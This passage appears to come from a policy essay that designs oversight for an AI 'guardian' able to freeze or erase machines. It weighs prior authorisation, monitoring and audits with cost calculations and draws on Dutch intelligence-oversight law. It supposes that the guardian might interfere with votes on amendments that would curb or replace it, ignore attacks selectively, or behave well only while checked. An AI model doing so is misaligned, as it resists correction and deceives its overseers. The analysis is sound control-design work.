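| Harm prevented | All of it, if the reviewer refuses | Whatever has not yet happened when the pause takes effect | Only what remedies can undo, plus some later abuses |
| Main failure | A convincing request hides the aim | The harm is done before anyone responds | Most improper acts fall outside the sample |

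The €466 is the Dutch commission's 2025 budget divided by the number of requests it reviewed. The other two figures are based on the assumption that examining an alarm or auditing a decision also costs €466, and they spread the cost of about 1,000 such reviews over all 100,000 decisions. None of the three includes the guardian's cost of preparing requests and records.

### A simple rule for choosing

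The rule below is only an illustration, because nobody knows the true values for a guardian. Let *q* be the chance that an act has an improper purpose, and *H* the harm it does if so. A prior reviewer catches the improper purpose with probability *a* and prevents all the harm, which saves *q* × *H* × *a* on average. An auditor catches it with probability *p* but can undo only a share *R* of the harm, which saves *q* × *H* × *p* × *R*. Prior authorisation is therefore better than an audit when

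*q* × *H* × (*a* − *pR*) > the added cost of delay and review

Suppose one act in 5,000 is improper, so *q* is 0.0002, and an improper act does €1,000,000 of harm. The prior reviewer catches 30% of improper acts, and the auditor, who has more evidence, catches 50%.

| Share of harm that can be undone (*R*) | Saved by prior authorisation | Saved by an audit | Advantage of prior authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
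| 0 | €60 | €0 | €60 |
| 0.2 | €60 | €20 | €40 |
| 1 | €60 | €100 | −€40 |

If more than 60% of the harm can be undone, the audit is better even if prior authorisation costs nothing extra.

The savings are small because improper acts are rare. At €466 per request, adding prior authorisation would not be worthwhile for this act even if none of the harm could be undone. It would be worthwhile only if the harm exceeded about €7.8 million or the chance of an improper purpose exceeded about one in 640. Prior authorisation therefore makes sense only for acts that are unusually harmful or unusually likely to be improper.

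Auditors catch 50% of improper acts only if they examine every act of this kind. If they examine a 1% sample, *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.005 and the audit saves at most €1 per act. Prior authorisation would then save at least €59 more but cost about €460 more.

Delay can easily outweigh both figures because it affects every proper act too. If a real attack does €1,000 of damage an hour, making the guardian wait an hour costs nearly €1,000 per request. The added cost should also include mistaken refusals. A reviewer who wrongly refused 1% of proper requests, allowing €50,000 of damage each time, would add about €500 per request.

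The same approach works for live monitoring if *R* becomes the share of harm still to come when the pause takes effect. A monitor that caught 40% of improper acts and paused them with 90% of the harm still to come would save €72 per act, before subtracting the cost of pausing proper acts by mistake.

The rule compares prior authorisation and audits as alternatives, but a mandate can require both. When 20% of the harm can be undone, using both saves €74, compared with €60 for prior authorisation alone. The €74 figure assumes that the two reviewers make mistakes independently, but a false reason that persuades the first may also persuade the second. The calculation also leaves out later abuses that an audit might prevent.

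### The Dutch Temporary Act

The Netherlands has tried moving some review from before a power is used to during and after its use. Its Temporary Act took effect in July 2024 and covers investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes, such as Russia and China. Raad van State (2022), the council that advises on Dutch bills, set out the government's reasons when it reviewed the original proposal.

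In these investigations, the intelligence services often do not know at the start whose machines they will need to enter, and their targets keep switching machines. Under the older law, extending an operation to another machine required a new approval procedure. The bill made it easier to add machines to an existing approval, with supervision by a separate committee, the CTIVD. Unlike the TIB, which reviews requests beforehand, the CTIVD has direct and unlimited access to the services' systems. The bill also made some of the CTIVD's rulings binding for the first time.

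The Raad van State thought this later supervision would make up for the loss of prior review, but it doubted that operations would become much faster. Under the bill, the TIB would still rule on a hacking operation before the services broke in. The CTIVD could then make binding rulings on the preliminary scan, the technical risks and any added machines, and non-binding findings on the rest. A complaint or an appeal could lead to further rulings. A guardian could likewise be slower overall if its mandate replaced one approval with several later checks.

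The services used the Act for only 70 of their requests in 2025, or 1.5%. TIB's count excludes requests for one kind of real-time phone and location data. TIB found three of the 70 unlawful, which is close to its rate for all requests. But so few cases are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 12%.

One reason for the limited use was that the CTIVD, the later supervisor, was not ready. According to the Dutch government's *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet* (2025), an early review of how the Act was working, problems with the CTIVD's offices kept it from fully supervising the Act until October 2025, 15 months after the Act took effect. The TIB would assess requests only if the CTIVD could supervise what followed, so the services could use several of the new powers only in pilots or not at all. They tested the power to add machines or other identifiers to a running operation in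 just three requests.

The TIB's condition was sensible, and a guardian's mandate should include a similar one. If a power depends on later review, the guardian should not receive it until the reviewers have the staff, premises and access they need.

### Appeals, longer rulings and incomplete evidence

The Temporary Act also allows ministers to appeal the overseers' binding rulings. They have done so once, in the case where a court annulled a TIB refusal that relied on mistaken facts. The ministers welcome the new procedure because it brings disputes quickly to the highest administrative court.

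The possibility of appeal has created more work for the TIB. In a letter to parliament, the TIB (2025) explains that it used to tell the services in its rulings what was wrong with a request. The rulings now have to cover every legal point that played a part, in case of an appeal, so they have become much longer. The TIB also prepared for another appeal that never came, which put considerable pressure on its staff.

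A few rulings under the Act took more than four weeks. *Beantwoording inzake Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet* (2026), the Dutch government's answers to parliament, says the TIB received three extra full-time posts because of the Act. Ministers also want a legal deadline for the TIB's decisions, but the TIB sees disadvantages in that. A deadline for the guardian's reviewers could likewise lead to hasty rulings unless they had enough staff.

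The ministers and the TIB disagree about what the Act has achieved so far. The ministers say it made the services faster and more flexible where they could use it, but base this on interviews with the services' own staff. The TIB saw no significant extra results from hacking operations under the Act. Both call the evidence incomplete because the services have barely used important parts of the Act. According to the ministers, the CTIVD made no binding finding that the services had used these powers unlawfully, but it could not supervise them fully for most of the period.

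The TIB is more positive about a rule, absent from the older law, that lets it share findings with the CTIVD. The two bodies want to merge into a single overseer that handles approval, supervision and complaints. Such a body could follow an operation from start to finish, but its auditors might be reluctant to criticise their colleagues' approvals. For the guardian, one organisation could hold all the review records, as long as different people approved and audited each freeze.

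### Safeguards at every stage

Human rights law also limits how much later review can replace prior authorisation. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights examined Britain's bulk interception of communications. The court looked for "end-to-end safeguards" because the intrusion on people's privacy increases with each stage of the process. It considered the lack of independent authorisation a fundamental deficiency.

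A press release from the European Court of Human Rights (2021) describes two more gaps. Officials did not have to specify in warrant applications what kinds of communications they might examine. They also did not need prior internal approval to search for a particular person's email address or other identifier.

In the Raad van State's reading, the court judges a system of oversight as a whole, so strong safeguards at one stage can often make up for weaker ones at another. But the British case suggests that a complete lack of independent authorisation is hard to make up for.

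The judgment doesn't apply directly to a freeze, which can do serious harm from its first minute. It is more relevant to what the guardian does with the data on the frozen machines. Copying the data is intrusive, searching it for one person's name is more so, and using the results against that person is worse still. If a reviewer approves a freeze to stop an attack, the guardian should still need separate approval to search the data for the names of people who support an amendment.

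### Assigning four decisions

The mandate could sort decisions by risk. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, a proposal from a former Google DeepMind employee, does this for companies that sell AI to governments. A review body would examine a contract before signing, normally within ten business days, if it might involve choosing targets for force or profiling people from bulk data. Other contracts could start immediately, with a check within 15 business days and yearly audits of a sample.

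The body in this proposal can only advise the company's leaders, although employees would learn from a yearly report how often the leaders had overruled the body. The guardian's reviewers would need the power to block an act. The quick follow-up check would also be useful for the guardian, because it could catch a risky act that had been misclassified as low-risk.

The table assigns four of the guardian's decisions to a mix of reviews.

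| Decision | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible: erasing a machine's storage | A panel must approve it | A monitor confirms the target before erasure starts | Auditors examine every case |
| Urgent and mostly reversible: freezing three machines during an attack | A class approval covers the first two hours | A monitor watches throughout, and a reviewer must approve any extension | Auditors examine a random share and every complaint |
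| Routine: blocking one connection for ten minutes | A class approval covers it | An automated monitor checks it | Auditors examine a random 1% |
| Affecting an amendment: freezing a centre two days before the vote | A reviewer on duty can approve two hours, and a panel must approve anything longer | A person watches throughout | Auditors examine and replay every case |

A program should sort each decision by facts the guardian cannot change, such as the date of a vote, rather than by the guardian's description of the decision. If a decision fits more than one row, the strictest review should apply.

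Erasing storage is seldom urgent, because the guardian can freeze the machine first and ask for approval while it is off. If the erasure would do €10 million of harm, prior authorisation would save €600 per request on the earlier assumptions, more than it costs. Alternatively, the custodians could keep a sealed copy of the data. That would make much of the harm reversible and weaken the case for panel approval, although the copy might contain dangerous attack tools.

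The urgent freeze gets its strictest human review after two hours, when inspectors may already have reported. Requiring approval then should catch an improper purpose better than requiring it before the freeze, and it doesn't delay the response to a real attack.

Prior authorisation would waste money for the routine block. If an improper block did €100 of harm, reviewing every routine block beforehand would save less than one cent per block. Auditors should still compare blocks across communities, because the guardian could use thousands of small acts to favour one community over another.

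### When the framework itself is up for a vote

An amendment could reduce the guardian's powers or replace it, so the guardian may have a stronger motive to interfere here than in other decisions. In the earlier example, 10 of about 1,010 decisions just before votes were improper, so *q* is about 1% instead of 0.02%. If each improper decision did €1 million of harm and 20% of it could be undone, prior authorisation would save about €2,000 more per request than an audit.

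Nobody can put an exact price on a spoiled vote, but on the same assumptions, prior authorisation would still be worth its review cost if the harm were only about €235,000.

The reviewers may also have a stake in the amendment. If it would abolish their panel, they might approve a freeze that could stop it from passing. The mandate should therefore assign these cases to people whose jobs the amendment would not affect.

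Reviewing each freeze would also miss attacks that the guardian chose to ignore. Before such a vote, auditors should examine every serious threat the guardian decided not to act on, within hours where possible, because another defender might still have time to help.

### Moving a class of acts to stricter review

The first assignment of decisions to reviews will rely on guesses and should be revised in light of audit findings. Suppose reviewers have approved in advance a class of freezes lasting up to six hours, and the guardian orders 1,000 of them a year. The reviewers assumed that one in 5,000 would be improper and that each improper freeze would do €100,000 of irreversible harm. On those assumptions, approving each freeze individually would save only €6 per freeze.

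Auditors examine 200 of these freezes at random and confirm that two were improper. If they recognise half of the improper acts they examine, about 2% of freezes in the class are improper. Individual approval would now save €600 per freeze and cost €466, so the class should lose its advance approval.

With only two cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. At the low end, individual approval would save only about €73 per freeze. But if the original assumption had been right, auditors would have had only about a one in 5,000 chance of finding two or more cases. Applying the stricter review for 90 days, and meanwhile auditing more of the earlier freezes, would be reasonable.

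The auditors should confirm each finding before they count it towards moving a class of decisions to a different kind of review. If they wrongly flagged 1% of proper acts, they would expect two false flags in a sample of 200, even from a guardian that had done nothing wrong. A second team could check the flagged decisions by replaying them.

Stricter review takes different forms for different problems. Requiring approval before every freeze could leave communities exposed during an attack, so the mandate might require a reviewer's approval after one hour rather than six. If the guardian had been ignoring some attacks, requiring approval for its freezes would not help, and auditors would need to examine more of its decisions not to act.

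The class should return to lighter review more slowly than it left. On these assumptions, individual approval is worthwhile when more than about 1.6% of the freezes are improper. Auditors who recognise half of the improper acts would need to review about 390 freezes in a row without finding an improper one to be 95% confident that the rate was below that level.

Even then, the guardian would have behaved well while it knew a reviewer was checking every freeze, and it might behave differently once the checks stopped. Reviewers could restore the advance approval but have auditors examine half the freezes for several months, then reduce the share to the original 20% if they find no problems. The mandate should set these thresholds in advance so nobody can change them to suit a particular community or vote.
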